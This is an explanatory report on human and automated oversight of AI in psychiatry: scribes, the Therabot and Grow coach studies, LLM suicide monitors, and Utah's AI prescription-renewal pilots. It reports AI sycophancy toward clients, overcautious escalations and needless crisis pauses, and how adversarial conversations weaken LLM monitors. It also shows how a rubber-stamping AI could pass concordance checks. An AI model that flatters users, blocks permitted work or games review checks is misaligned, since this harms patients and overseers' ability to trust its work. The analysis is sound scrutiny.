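The evidence on whether AI scribes save time is mixed. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that in simulated primary care visits, documentation took up 36 percent of the visit without a scribe and 11 percent with one, but visits did not become significantly shorter. In the systematic review, the pooled estimate showed less documentation time with scribes, but it was too uncertain to rule out either a large saving or extra work.

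*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* also cites a multi-site study in which clinicians with scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. For a psychiatrist with eight one-hour appointments, that would be about 1.7 minutes per patient. If checking each note properly took two minutes longer than those clinicians' existing checks, the saving would disappear.

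AI-drafted messages have shown less benefit. In one trial reviewed by Hu and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. In another deployment, drafts saved no time, although clinicians reported less exhaustion. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) analyzed 146,000 conversations between primary care physicians and their patients and found that fixing a flawed draft can take a physician extra time.

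In psychiatry, an AI scribe may help more by letting clinicians pay attention to the patient than by saving time. In the Dubai study, an actor playing someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept picking at her dress, which a transcript would not show. Psychiatrists who were typing took a while to notice, while those using the scribe noticed the first time she did it. Psychiatrists also said they had time to ask about past trauma when using the scribe. However, the actors weren't ill, and everyone was trying the scribe for the first time.

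That freedom may make the draft harder to check. One of the psychiatrists was relieved at no longer having to remember the whole conversation, but a clinician who hasn't taken notes or tried to remember what the patient said has less to compare the draft with. Nevada requires providers to "independently review" AI-generated session notes, which they can do only if they have something other than the draft to rely on.

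### How a wrong phrase lasts

Suppose the AI scribe records an overdose by Maria's brother as her own, and her psychiatrist signs the note at the end of a long day. Someone adds "previous suicide attempt" to her problem list. The next doctor copies her history into a new note to spare her from talking about the overdose again. A second AI tool then includes the overdose in a summary for the hospital.

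The overdose now appears in three more places, which a reader may mistake for independent confirmation. If it has become a coded entry, a suicide-risk model that uses past poisonings may raise Maria's score. A clinician who gets the warning and checks her record will then find the overdose there. The clinician is in the loop and has looked at the evidence, but the record contains the same mistake that led to the warning.

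The false history could then affect decisions. A doctor might prescribe only a week of tablets at a time, or a hospital might take the overdose into account when deciding whether to detain her. Correcting the original note wouldn't correct the copies. None of the studies above followed an error through later records, so it is unclear how often this happens.

An omission can last just as long. If nobody asks Maria about periods of elation but her note lists them as "denied", her next psychiatrist may see no need to ask. Marking them "not assessed" would prompt the question. The Dubai scribe marked some missing topics this way, including one patient's forensic history.

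Maria is the person most likely to spot the false record of an overdose, if she reads her notes. But both of the Berlin psychopathology drafts described above wrongly cast doubt on the patient's insight into their illness. If Maria's notes included the same mistake, a clinician might read her denial of the overdose as another symptom.

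## Can clinicians oversee AI that talks with patients?

A psychiatrist can wait until the end of the day to review a draft note, but a chatbot replies to patients within seconds. If a clinician had to approve each reply first, a patient who wrote at night might wait until morning for an answer. Most services that let AI talk with patients therefore let it reply without approval and rely on staff or software to notice problems.

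Under a Vermont law from June 2026, patients may receive mental health advice written by AI only after a licensed professional has checked it, according to Valley News (2026). If that rule covers every message in a live chat, neither Dartmouth's Therabot nor Grow Therapy's coach would comply, because people check their replies only after patients have read them.

### The Therabot trial

The Therabot trial, published in March 2025, was the first of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues recruited 210 US adults who had depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app sent its users daily prompts to talk with it. For the next four weeks, they could still use it but got no prompts.

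The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after four weeks, scores on a standard depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group. A fall of at least 5 points counts as clinically meaningful. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations each. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51 percent average reduction in depression symptoms, but some of that would have happened without Therabot, since the waiting group improved too.

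Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, and staff intervened about once for every 1,000 messages.

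Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies and considered Therabot's "human-in-the-loop" approach the most rigorous. But staff reviewed each message only after it was sent, so participants who got inappropriate advice had already seen it when staff contacted them.

The trial compared Therabot backed by staff with a waiting list, and no group used Therabot without staff. The staff intervened only 28 times among 106 people, so they probably don't explain most of the improvement in symptoms. Their effect on safety is less clear, because nobody knows what would have happened if no one had been reading those 15 messages. The trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, so staff in an ordinary clinic would probably need to intervene more often.

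Heinz similarly said that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, and that a study team must be able to intervene, possibly at once. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies, and Heinz couldn't say whether or when the public would get it.

Few other chatbots have had this much supervision. Most of the studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot, and only two formally tracked harmful events. The reviewers nevertheless doubt that services outside a trial could check every interaction, and suggest that software pick out conversations for people to read.

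### The case against reading everything

Grow Therapy's coach works much as they suggest. Clients used it for 352,649 conversations over ten months, and Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians review every output fails at this scale and may make patients less safe. They call their alternative human-on-the-loop oversight. But Manoj Kanagaraj, a Grow co-founder who co-wrote the paper, said in a June announcement from Grow Therapy (2026) that the company's model keeps a licensed therapist "in the loop".

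The number of conversations is not a strong reason to rule out having clinicians read them all. If a clinician needs five minutes to read each one, reading them all would take about 29,000 hours, or ten months' work for about 23 clinicians at 30 hours a week. That would be expensive, but more than half of the 25,000-plus clinicians in Grow's network have at least one client who uses the coach. If they read their own clients' conversations, each would spend an average of about 14 minutes a month.

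Approving each reply in advance would be much harder. Clients use the coach between sessions and outside office hours, so a therapist would have to be available whenever a client wanted to talk.

Scult and colleagues also argue that people are bad at watching for rare errors. They cite *Researches on the Measurement of Human Performance*, by the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key on the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A clinician reading chatbot conversations has a similar problem if the chatbot is usually right. At the rate in the Therabot trial, a reviewer would read about 1,000 participant messages, and the replies to them, for each one that needed action.

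Reading a conversation is more interesting than watching a dial, though, and therapists can take a break or reread a passage. They also have a reason to care what a client wrote. But the primary care physicians who missed two-thirds of the planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages had only 18 messages to review, so reviewers can do badly without being tired or bored. Scult and colleagues didn't compare their system with one in which clinicians read everything, so they haven't shown which is safer.

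### Grow's three layers

The first layer of oversight limits what the coach may do. Licensed psychologists wrote its instructions, which draw on common forms of psychotherapy. The instructions tell it to help clients reflect and practice skills, not provide treatment. It shouldn't diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through traumatic memories or handle a crisis. If a client needs any of these, it should direct them to their therapist or other help.

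Grow tests each new version of its coach on simulated conversations before release. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they have been taking extra doses of a prescribed medicine. A test that used only the first message would miss the danger. Other tests try to trick the coach into dropping its limits, or check that it doesn't treat ordinary distress as an emergency. A separate LLM grades the results against criteria that clinicians wrote. If a version passes, Grow gives it to some clients and compares it with the current one.

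Therapists can also decide that the coach is wrong for a client. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* warns that the coach may not suit people with active psychosis, a severe crisis or poor insight into their condition. This helps only if the therapist knows about the problem, and Maria's therapist might not know that she has ever been manic.

The second layer works during the conversation. While one LLM writes the coach's reply, another checks the client's message for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, violence by a partner, and medical emergencies. At lower levels of concern, the system asks a question or offers information. For example, it may ask a client who describes conflict with a partner whether they feel safe at home. At higher levels, it pauses the chat, shows the 988 crisis line number, and alerts the therapist.

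Therapists at Grow Therapy can normally read their clients' conversations with the AI, but in private mode they receive only the messages the system flags as possible safety concerns. If the safety LLM misses a warning sign in this mode, the therapist has no way to notice it.

The third layer checks how well the other two work. An LLM scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Licensed psychologists and social workers then read a selection of flagged and random conversations and use what they find to change the coach's instructions, the alert thresholds and the automated scoring.

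### What clinicians found in the conversations

The reviewers found that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need. A client who wanted help with a racing heart could find the chat paused and a suicide hotline on the screen. Grow changed the thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that needless interruptions fell and the system became no worse at detecting real danger.

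The coach also sided with clients in personal conflicts, a fault called sycophancy. In a mock conversation illustrating this, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder who snaps at people. The coach calls the friendship unhealthy, suggests keeping a distance and never asks what else might be going on. Grow's team found that the coach's memory of earlier messages contributed to the problem, because the coach gradually adopted the client's view of events. When they gave it less of the conversation to remember, its score for avoiding sycophancy improved.

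A clinician who approved one reply at a time might have missed this, because each reply could seem kind and reasonable. The problem appears only over a whole conversation or across many conversations. The strongest argument for Grow's approach is that it can find such patterns.

However, shortening the coach's memory could make it miss warning signs that appear far apart in a conversation. If Maria tells the coach that she has hardly slept and, much later in the same conversation, that she has just bought a second car, the coach needs to remember both to recognize possible mania. Scult and colleagues don't report whether the shorter memory made the coach worse at connecting such clues.

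### Missing results

Scult and colleagues don't report how many crises the system missed, how quickly therapists responded to alerts or whether clients' symptoms improved. The paper shows that Grow has a process for finding and correcting faults, but without these results it doesn't show that the coach is safe or that it helps.

The paper does report that clients' language became more positive by the end of 62 percent of conversations, and that clients seemed more motivated or ready to act by the end of 65 percent. But an LLM made these judgments, and the study had no comparison group. A coach that always took the client's side might do well on both measures.

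An LLM also scores how sycophantic the coach is, so the reported improvement may partly reflect what that LLM classifies as sycophancy. Grow checks its automated grader against clinicians' ratings of sampled conversations, but the paper doesn't report how closely the grader and clinicians agree.

The most useful figure compares the automated scores with human judgment. Clinicians confirmed that a conversation was poor about four times as often when the software had flagged it as low quality. That sounds reassuring, but the share of poor conversations that the flags catch also depends on how many conversations the software flags. If it flags a share *q* of them, it catches

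4*q* / (1 + 3*q*)

of the poor ones. If the software flagged 10 percent of conversations, it would catch only 31 percent of the poor ones. If it flagged 30 percent, it would catch 63 percent. Scult and colleagues say that the flags capture a substantial proportion of the problems but don't give the figure. If the reviewers could see the automated score, it may also have influenced their ratings.

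The random sample could show how often the safety system misses a crisis, but it would have to be large. If clinicians read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and found no missed crisis, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. In a service of Grow's size, that rate would mean about 350 missed crises in ten months.

Three of the five authors work for Grow, a fourth advises the company, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. Researchers at Stanford are studying how often leading AI models respond harmfully in such situations, and whether adding a safety reviewer model reduces the harm. They will use anonymized cases that Grow's screening software sent for human review. The study should show how well models handle dangers the software detected, but it can't reveal any the software missed.

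### Can an LLM recognize suicidal thoughts in a long conversation?

Grow's approach depends heavily on its safety LLM, because a therapist is unlikely to act on a danger that the software doesn't flag. The best controlled comparison of LLMs and clinicians on this task is a preregistered study, *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers inserted 400 statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts, into transcripts of real psychotherapy and synthetic conversations, up to 200 turns after the start. Forty-nine LLMs and eight clinicians then judged whether each statement was suicidal.

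The study measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of suicidal statements a reader catches with the share of the reader's flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. A reader who catches 86 percent of suicidal statements, and whose flags are 86 percent correct, scores 0.86.

Clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a conversation and after 200 turns. Larger and newer LLMs did better overall. The LLMs got worse as conversations grew longer, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians after 200 turns. If Grow's monitor is as good as these models, replacing it with a clinician could make detection worse.

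The researchers tested the 12 best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The content of the earlier messages affected performance more than the length of the conversation did, and performance fell furthest when those messages were adversarial, meaning designed to make the model misbehave. Repeating the instructions to the model recovered most of the loss in therapy conversations (a median of 89 percent) but much less in one type of adversarial conversation (38 percent).

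The clinicians' steady scores are only weak evidence that people can stay vigilant, because the clinicians had to judge a particular statement each time, which is easier than noticing one worrying sentence after hours of uneventful conversations. The F1 score also gives similar weight to missed suicidal statements and false alarms, although missing a statement is more dangerous. And suicidal statements are probably much rarer in an ordinary coaching service than in this test, so a larger share of the alerts would be false.

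How much of a conversation a model receives, and in what form, may also affect how it responds to danger. For *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote eight fictional conversations in which a user's suicide risk rises over five messages. Experts decided when each user needed real-world help before the researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao.

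| How the chatbot received the messages | Recommended suitable help in time |
|---|---|
| Only the latest message | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| An ordinary conversation with the chatbot's replies | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| All the user's messages so far, in one prompt | 21 of 24 (88%) |

The single prompt left out the chatbot's earlier replies and included an instruction to consider everything the user had said. The researchers can't tell which of these changes helped. The advantage over an ordinary conversation was large for Doubao but absent for ChatGPT. The chatbots were also answering users rather than monitoring another AI. Still, the results suggest that a safety model reading one message at a time could miss danger that becomes clear only when the messages are read together.

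After recognizing danger, a clinician also has to explore it. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), an LLM interviewing simulated patients detected safety concerns more often than clinicians did, but explored them less than half as often. In most runs, the patient mentioned passive suicidal thoughts and the LLM changed the subject. A clinician would normally ask how often the thoughts come and whether the patient has a plan. If the coach changes the subject, the therapist who gets an alert may have only one worrying sentence to go on.

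### Misses in real conversations

Real users can be harder for software to interpret than test cases. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the paper's six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. As at Grow, a separate safety system monitors the conversation.

The researchers had another LLM reread the conversations, and it flagged 800 that might mention suicide or self-harm. The safety system had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed that the system had missed 80 genuine cases. Even if all 456 were genuine, the system missed 15 percent of the genuine cases in this group.

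Ash itself gave crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts or self-harm scars, and colors showed how close the user was to acting. The safety system missed the meaning of later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot detected it. Two AI systems can therefore protect a patient better than one if they tend to miss different things.

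The other three conversations mentioned self-harm without suicidal thoughts. In one, the user later wrote that the urge to cut had gone away after they talked with Ash. Counting who got a hotline number is therefore an imperfect way to measure who got help.

Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted the misses, because clinicians read only conversations that an LLM had flagged. If the safety system, the chatbot and the second LLM all misinterpreted a message, nobody would have found the mistake. Grow's random sample of unflagged conversations could catch such cases.

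### Using an LLM to grade the conversations

Clinicians can't score hundreds of thousands of conversations, so it matters whether an LLM grades them as a clinician would. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, using 90 conversations between general-purpose chatbots and LLMs playing users, some of them suicidal. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, directed the user to human help, responded supportively and stayed within its role.

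The clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An LLM using the same criteria agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81. The comparison slightly favors the LLM, because a majority view is less erratic than one person's rating, but the LLM clearly applied the criteria much as clinicians did.

This makes Grow's use of an LLM grader more plausible but doesn't show that Grow's grader is accurate. Bentley and colleagues work for Spring Health, another mental health company, and tested detailed criteria for suicide risk, not sycophancy. No conversation was longer than 20 turns, and the clinicians had mixed opinions about how realistic the simulated users were.

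An LLM grader can also be consistently wrong about something its designers didn't think to include. The clinicians who read Grow's conversations noticed that the coach was taking sides, so the company could adjust the system. If a company stopped using clinicians because its grader's judgments matched theirs, it might never discover the next fault of this kind.

### An alert at three in the morning

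Suppose Maria tells the coach at three in the morning that she has collected enough pills to kill herself. If the safety LLM works, an alert appears on her therapist's dashboard. But nobody at Grow is reading in real time, and her therapist is asleep. If the therapist first opens the dashboard at nine, Maria has been without the coach for six hours, and any help she got in that time depended on her calling someone.

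Grow Therapy gives therapists a script for telling clients that messages to the coach "aren't monitored in real time, so it's not for crisis situations". People may not follow this warning when they are desperate. In the Therabot trial, use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night.

Pausing the coach prevents it from giving Maria a harmful reply, but it also ends the only conversation she was having. Scult and colleagues don't report how many clients contacted the crisis line after a pause, or how many closed the app instead.

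Some services send alerts to people whose job is to respond. Lyra Health's *What AI With “Human-in-the-Loop” Means at Lyra* (2026) describes a 24-hour care team that takes over when Lyra's AI detects risk. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a Spring Health trial of an early chatbot in which study clinicians received the alerts. Modern Health alerts the client's own therapist, although these alerts come from a questionnaire or a click on a crisis link rather than a chatbot. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes software that searches patients' messages to a health service for signs of a crisis and passes the flagged messages to specialists.

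| Service | Who receives the alert | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Grow Therapy's coach | Client's therapist | Not reported |
| Lyra Health | Care team on duty day and night | Not reported |
| Spring Health trial | Study clinicians | Within 2 hours for all 10 alerts |
| Modern Health | Client's therapist | Therapist must contact client within 72 hours |
| Messages to a health service | Crisis specialists | Daily median of 8 to 13 minutes |

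Before the health service in the last row introduced its software, patients waited more than nine hours on average for a response. Shortening that wait required both software that could find urgent messages and specialists who were ready to read them. Alerting a therapist who was asleep or with another patient would have saved much less time.

Human moderators can respond quickly if they are already in the conversation. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, AI helped moderators of live support sessions notice suicidal users. Moderators shared crisis resources on average about four minutes after their last question about the danger. They often used that time to confirm the risk and calm the person, which an automatic pause can't do.

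A service that responds quickly has to handle many false alarms. In the Spring Health trial, 10 of the 125 participants triggered an alert within two weeks, and none needed a phone call. Some had mentioned death while describing a panic attack or talking about a loved one. The company had deliberately made its software sensitive. It had also excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts, so the trial had little chance of finding a real crisis. At the same rate, a therapist with 30 clients using the chatbot would get two or three false alarms every two weeks, and might start leaving alerts until morning.

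Scheduling an AI's conversations with patients makes it easier to have a clinician on duty, but patients then can't talk whenever they need to. In August 2026, Limbic announced Unpacked, a service for older Americans on Medicare in which an AI delivers cognitive behavioral therapy in scheduled phone calls. Licensed clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over treatment.

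Therapists may have good reasons not to be available at all hours. Dominic Candido, a psychologist interviewed by Valley News, answers emergencies but not everyday questions between sessions, because he thinks constant access can make people dependent. An always-available coach changes this arrangement even if the therapist's hours stay the same. If Maria came to harm at five in the morning, the record would include an alert sent to her therapist two hours earlier.

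## What happens when clinician review is phased out?

Clinicians never approved the replies that Grow Therapy's coach sent to clients. In Utah's test of AI prescription renewals, by contrast, a physician approves every renewal at first, and the company can earn the right to drop that approval. Physicians then review renewals after they are issued, and eventually check only a sample.

Legion Health, a virtual clinic that has treated nearly 10,000 patients in Texas, plans to pilot the use of AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah. Utah signed an agreement with Legion in mid-March 2026 under its regulatory sandbox, which waives certain rules for a limited time so that officials can collect data. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reported on December 2 that Legion still planned to launch by the end of the year, so the pilot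 has no results yet. Results are available from an earlier pilot by the company Doctronic, which began in January and covers about 190 common drugs, including treatments for depression.

Federal and state laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

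### Who can use Legion's AI

Legion's AI may only renew drugs a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists sertraline, fluoxetine and other common antidepressants among the permitted drugs, along with buspirone and hydroxyzine, which treat anxiety. The agreement excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines, sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate and clozapine. It also excludes any drug that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring before renewal.

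These exclusions remove some of the worst dangers. Renewing lithium without a blood test, for example, could poison a patient whose lithium level has risen.

PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that patients must be stable and have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist. A psychiatric hospital stay in the past year disqualifies them. Fox News' *AI chatbots refilling psych meds sparks debate* reports that a recent dose change does too. Patients must also see a provider after a set number of renewals or a set period. The service should cost about $19 a month.

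Before each renewal, the AI asks about symptoms and side effects. It must escalate the case to a clinician if it finds signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, mania, worsening symptoms, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient's identity or prescription doesn't match. Patients can ask for a human at any time, and pharmacists can escalate a case too.

The agreement allows urgent cases up to 24 business hours to reach a provider's queue, TechRepublic reports, although the Utah Department of Commerce describes the AI's escalations as immediate. With eight-hour working days, that could mean three working days, and even then a provider may not have read the case. The AI could correctly refuse to renew a suicidal patient's prescription on Friday evening and leave the patient waiting for a provider until the following week.

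### Three stages of review

A Utah-licensed clinician must review each of Legion's first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98 percent. For the next 1,000 requests, the review comes afterward and agreement must exceed 99 percent. Clinicians then check random samples each month and audit cases after an incident.

Doctronic's stages are similar, but Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets no minimum for this rate of agreement, or concordance.

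| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | About 190, for many conditions | Selected psychiatric drugs |
| Approval before the pharmacy gets the renewal | First 250 patients (since changed) | First 250 requests |
| Concordance needed to move on | No figure in the agreement | Over 98% |
| Review of every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Concordance needed to move on | No figure in the agreement | Over 99% |
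| Final stage | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random monthly samples |

The state has since tightened the rule for Doctronic. Originally, 250 patients across the whole drug list were enough. If one in ten had been taking an antidepressant, Doctronic could have stopped getting advance approval for antidepressants after 25 such patients. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medications, plus the state's permission, before it can stop getting advance approval for that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

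That is a clear improvement, but much depends on how the state groups the drugs. Doctronic's drug list puts antidepressants in the same category as drugs for dementia, migraine and Parkinson's disease. It also includes nortriptyline and doxepin, older antidepressants that are much more dangerous in overdose than sertraline. Neither is among the Legion drugs that TechRepublic names.

### What the thresholds can show

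To exceed 98 percent concordance in 250 cases, an AI can have at most four disagreements with clinicians. To exceed 99 percent in 1,000 cases, it can have at most nine. With limits this low, chance can affect whether an AI passes. The table shows how often an AI would pass each stage at different long-run rates of disagreement.

| Long-run disagreement rate | Chance of passing the 250-case stage | Chance of passing the 1,000-case stage |
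|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Close to 0% |

The 1,000-case stage is much better at stopping a weak AI, but by then patients may already have taken the pills.

Neither threshold measures harm. If *n* patients come through without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95 percent confidence limit, which is roughly 3/*n*. For 250 cases that is about 1.2 percent, and for 1,000 it is 0.3 percent. In a service that renewed 50,000 prescriptions a year, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 150 seriously harmed patients. Some harm also appears only after the review. A clinician might approve a 90-day renewal in its first week, and the patient might become manic in its tenth.

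High concordance is also easy to reach when almost every request should be approved. Suppose 8 in every 1,000 requests come from patients who should be seen before their prescriptions are renewed. An AI that renewed everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.2 percent of the time. It would pass both stages, with two disagreements in the first 250 cases and eight in the next 1,000, without catching any of the dangerous cases. Legion's strict eligibility rules protect patients, but they also make the thresholds easier to meet because fewer unsuitable patients apply.

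Utah's newer pilot for acne treatment handles this problem better. According to the state's FAQ, the AI needs concordance of at least 95 percent and must not miss any "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that should halt the prescription. This rule allows more ordinary disagreements but no missed hard stops. An AI that approved everyone would fail if one of the patients was pregnant and the reviewers knew it.

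Monthly samples are too small to find rare mistakes quickly. Suppose an AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 500. A 10 percent sample, the top of Doctronic's range, has an 18 percent chance of including any of that month's mistakes. Over a year, the samples would include two or three of about 24 mistakes.

### Doctronic's first five months

Utah published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. The AI proposed renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31 percent of the escalations overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, physicians would therefore agree with about 655 proposed renewals, want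 more information for about 65, and consider about 87 of the 280 escalations overcautious.

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate | 280 | 193 | 87 |
| Total | 1,000 | 848 | 152 |

Overall concordance was therefore about 85 percent. Concordance on the proposed renewals alone was 91 percent, still well below Legion's first threshold. At that rate, 250 cases would produce 22 or 23 disagreements, and Legion is allowed four.

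Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more favorable figure of 97 percent, the share of proposed renewals that at least one physician considered appropriate. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. This method can only raise the figure, because the second physician did not review the 655 renewals the first had accepted, and might have found problems there too.

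Even 97 percent concordance would be too low for Legion to move on. Legion may score higher because its agreement excludes drugs that need laboratory tests, and missing test results were one reason Doctronic's reviewers hesitated. In that case, the higher concordance would reflect an easier drug list rather than a better AI.

The overcautious escalations took up patients' time but probably did little direct harm. State officials welcomed caution in a new system and said they weren't in a hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-CEO, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more renewals. Renewing every prescription in the cases physicians called overcautious would raise the renewal rate from 72 percent to about 81 percent. After such tuning, the AI might also renew prescriptions for some patients who should have seen a clinician.

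The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs their agreement to move to the next stage. By August, the state had started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analyses rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and physicians from none to "minor-to-moderate." Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses.

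Doctronic was still in its first stage in August, and the May figures remain the latest published results. They are a reason for caution rather than alarm, because a physician's request for a blood test doesn't mean the AI was wrong, and physicians reviewed every case before it went to the pharmacy.

The evidence from before the launch was weaker. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), an article sympathetic to the pilot, cites a study in which Doctronic's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. That study covered 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals, and Doctronic's two chief executives co-wrote it. The diagnoses matched in only 81 percent of cases, so in at least 91 visits the treatment plans matched even though the diagnoses differed.

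### When the reviewer sees only what the AI collected

Doctronic's physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. They could catch a mistake in its reasoning, such as ignoring a side effect the patient had mentioned. But if the patient hadn't mentioned the side effect, the AI and the physician would probably make the same mistake, and the case would count as agreement.

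Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI renewals are wrong, and that the problem is visible in the AI's notes in only 5 of them. A careful physician catches 4 of those 5 and never objects to a correct renewal. Concordance is then 99.6 percent, so the AI would comfortably pass Legion's second threshold, even though it is right only 98 percent of the time and 16 of its 20 mistakes remain after review.

Doctronic's AI checks a photograph of the pill bottle or label, a national database of dispensed prescriptions and the patient's own answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record could add, such as a recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient taking an antidepressant like sertraline, or a note that a doctor has stopped a drug whose old prescription still looks active.

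Maria could easily be such a patient. Suppose she has taken sertraline for a year, has never been hospitalized, and now sleeps four hours a night and feels wonderful. If the AI asks whether the drug is working, she will say yes. Legion's AI must escalate signs of mania, so it might escalate her case if it asks about her sleep and she answers accurately. If she says she sleeps well, a physician reading her answers will see a satisfied patient on a stable dose.

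Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, worries about this reliance on patients' own reports. He points out that patients may not recognize side effects, answer inaccurately, or change their answers to get the result they want. For example, a patient about to run out of pills has a good reason to tell the chatbot that everything is fine.

The same patient could lie to a psychiatrist. State officials also argue that ordinary renewals are often less careful than critics suggest. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they can't see. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. The officials argue that requiring full records would hold AI to a higher standard than several existing services.

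However, they concede that these comparisons aren't a complete defense, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient while the AI has only text, and because changes over time matter most in long-term treatment. Their compromise requires Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and to record why any patient refuses. Making this compulsory would shut out some patients, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

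The officials did not require records partly because physicians already review every renewal. That reason no longer applies when the pilot moves to its next stage.

### Would AI renewals improve access?

Utah's case for Legion begins with a shortage of mental health care. Up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to it, according to the state's Department of Commerce, and routine renewals take up clinicians' time. The shortage may get worse. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at Intermountain Health expects up to 40 percent of today's health care providers to have retired by 2035.

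Kious doubts that Legion's pilot will help much, because patients must already be stable and in care to qualify. Someone who has waited months for a first appointment has no prescription for the AI to renew.

The pilot could still help that person indirectly by freeing a psychiatrist's time. Suppose a renewal takes a clinician five minutes. If the AI escalated the same share of requests as Doctronic's did, it would handle 720 of every 1,000 alone and save 60 hours, enough for 60 one-hour first appointments. But clinics would have to use that time to see new patients. The saving would also begin only after the first stage, during which clinicians review every case and the AI adds a step without removing one.

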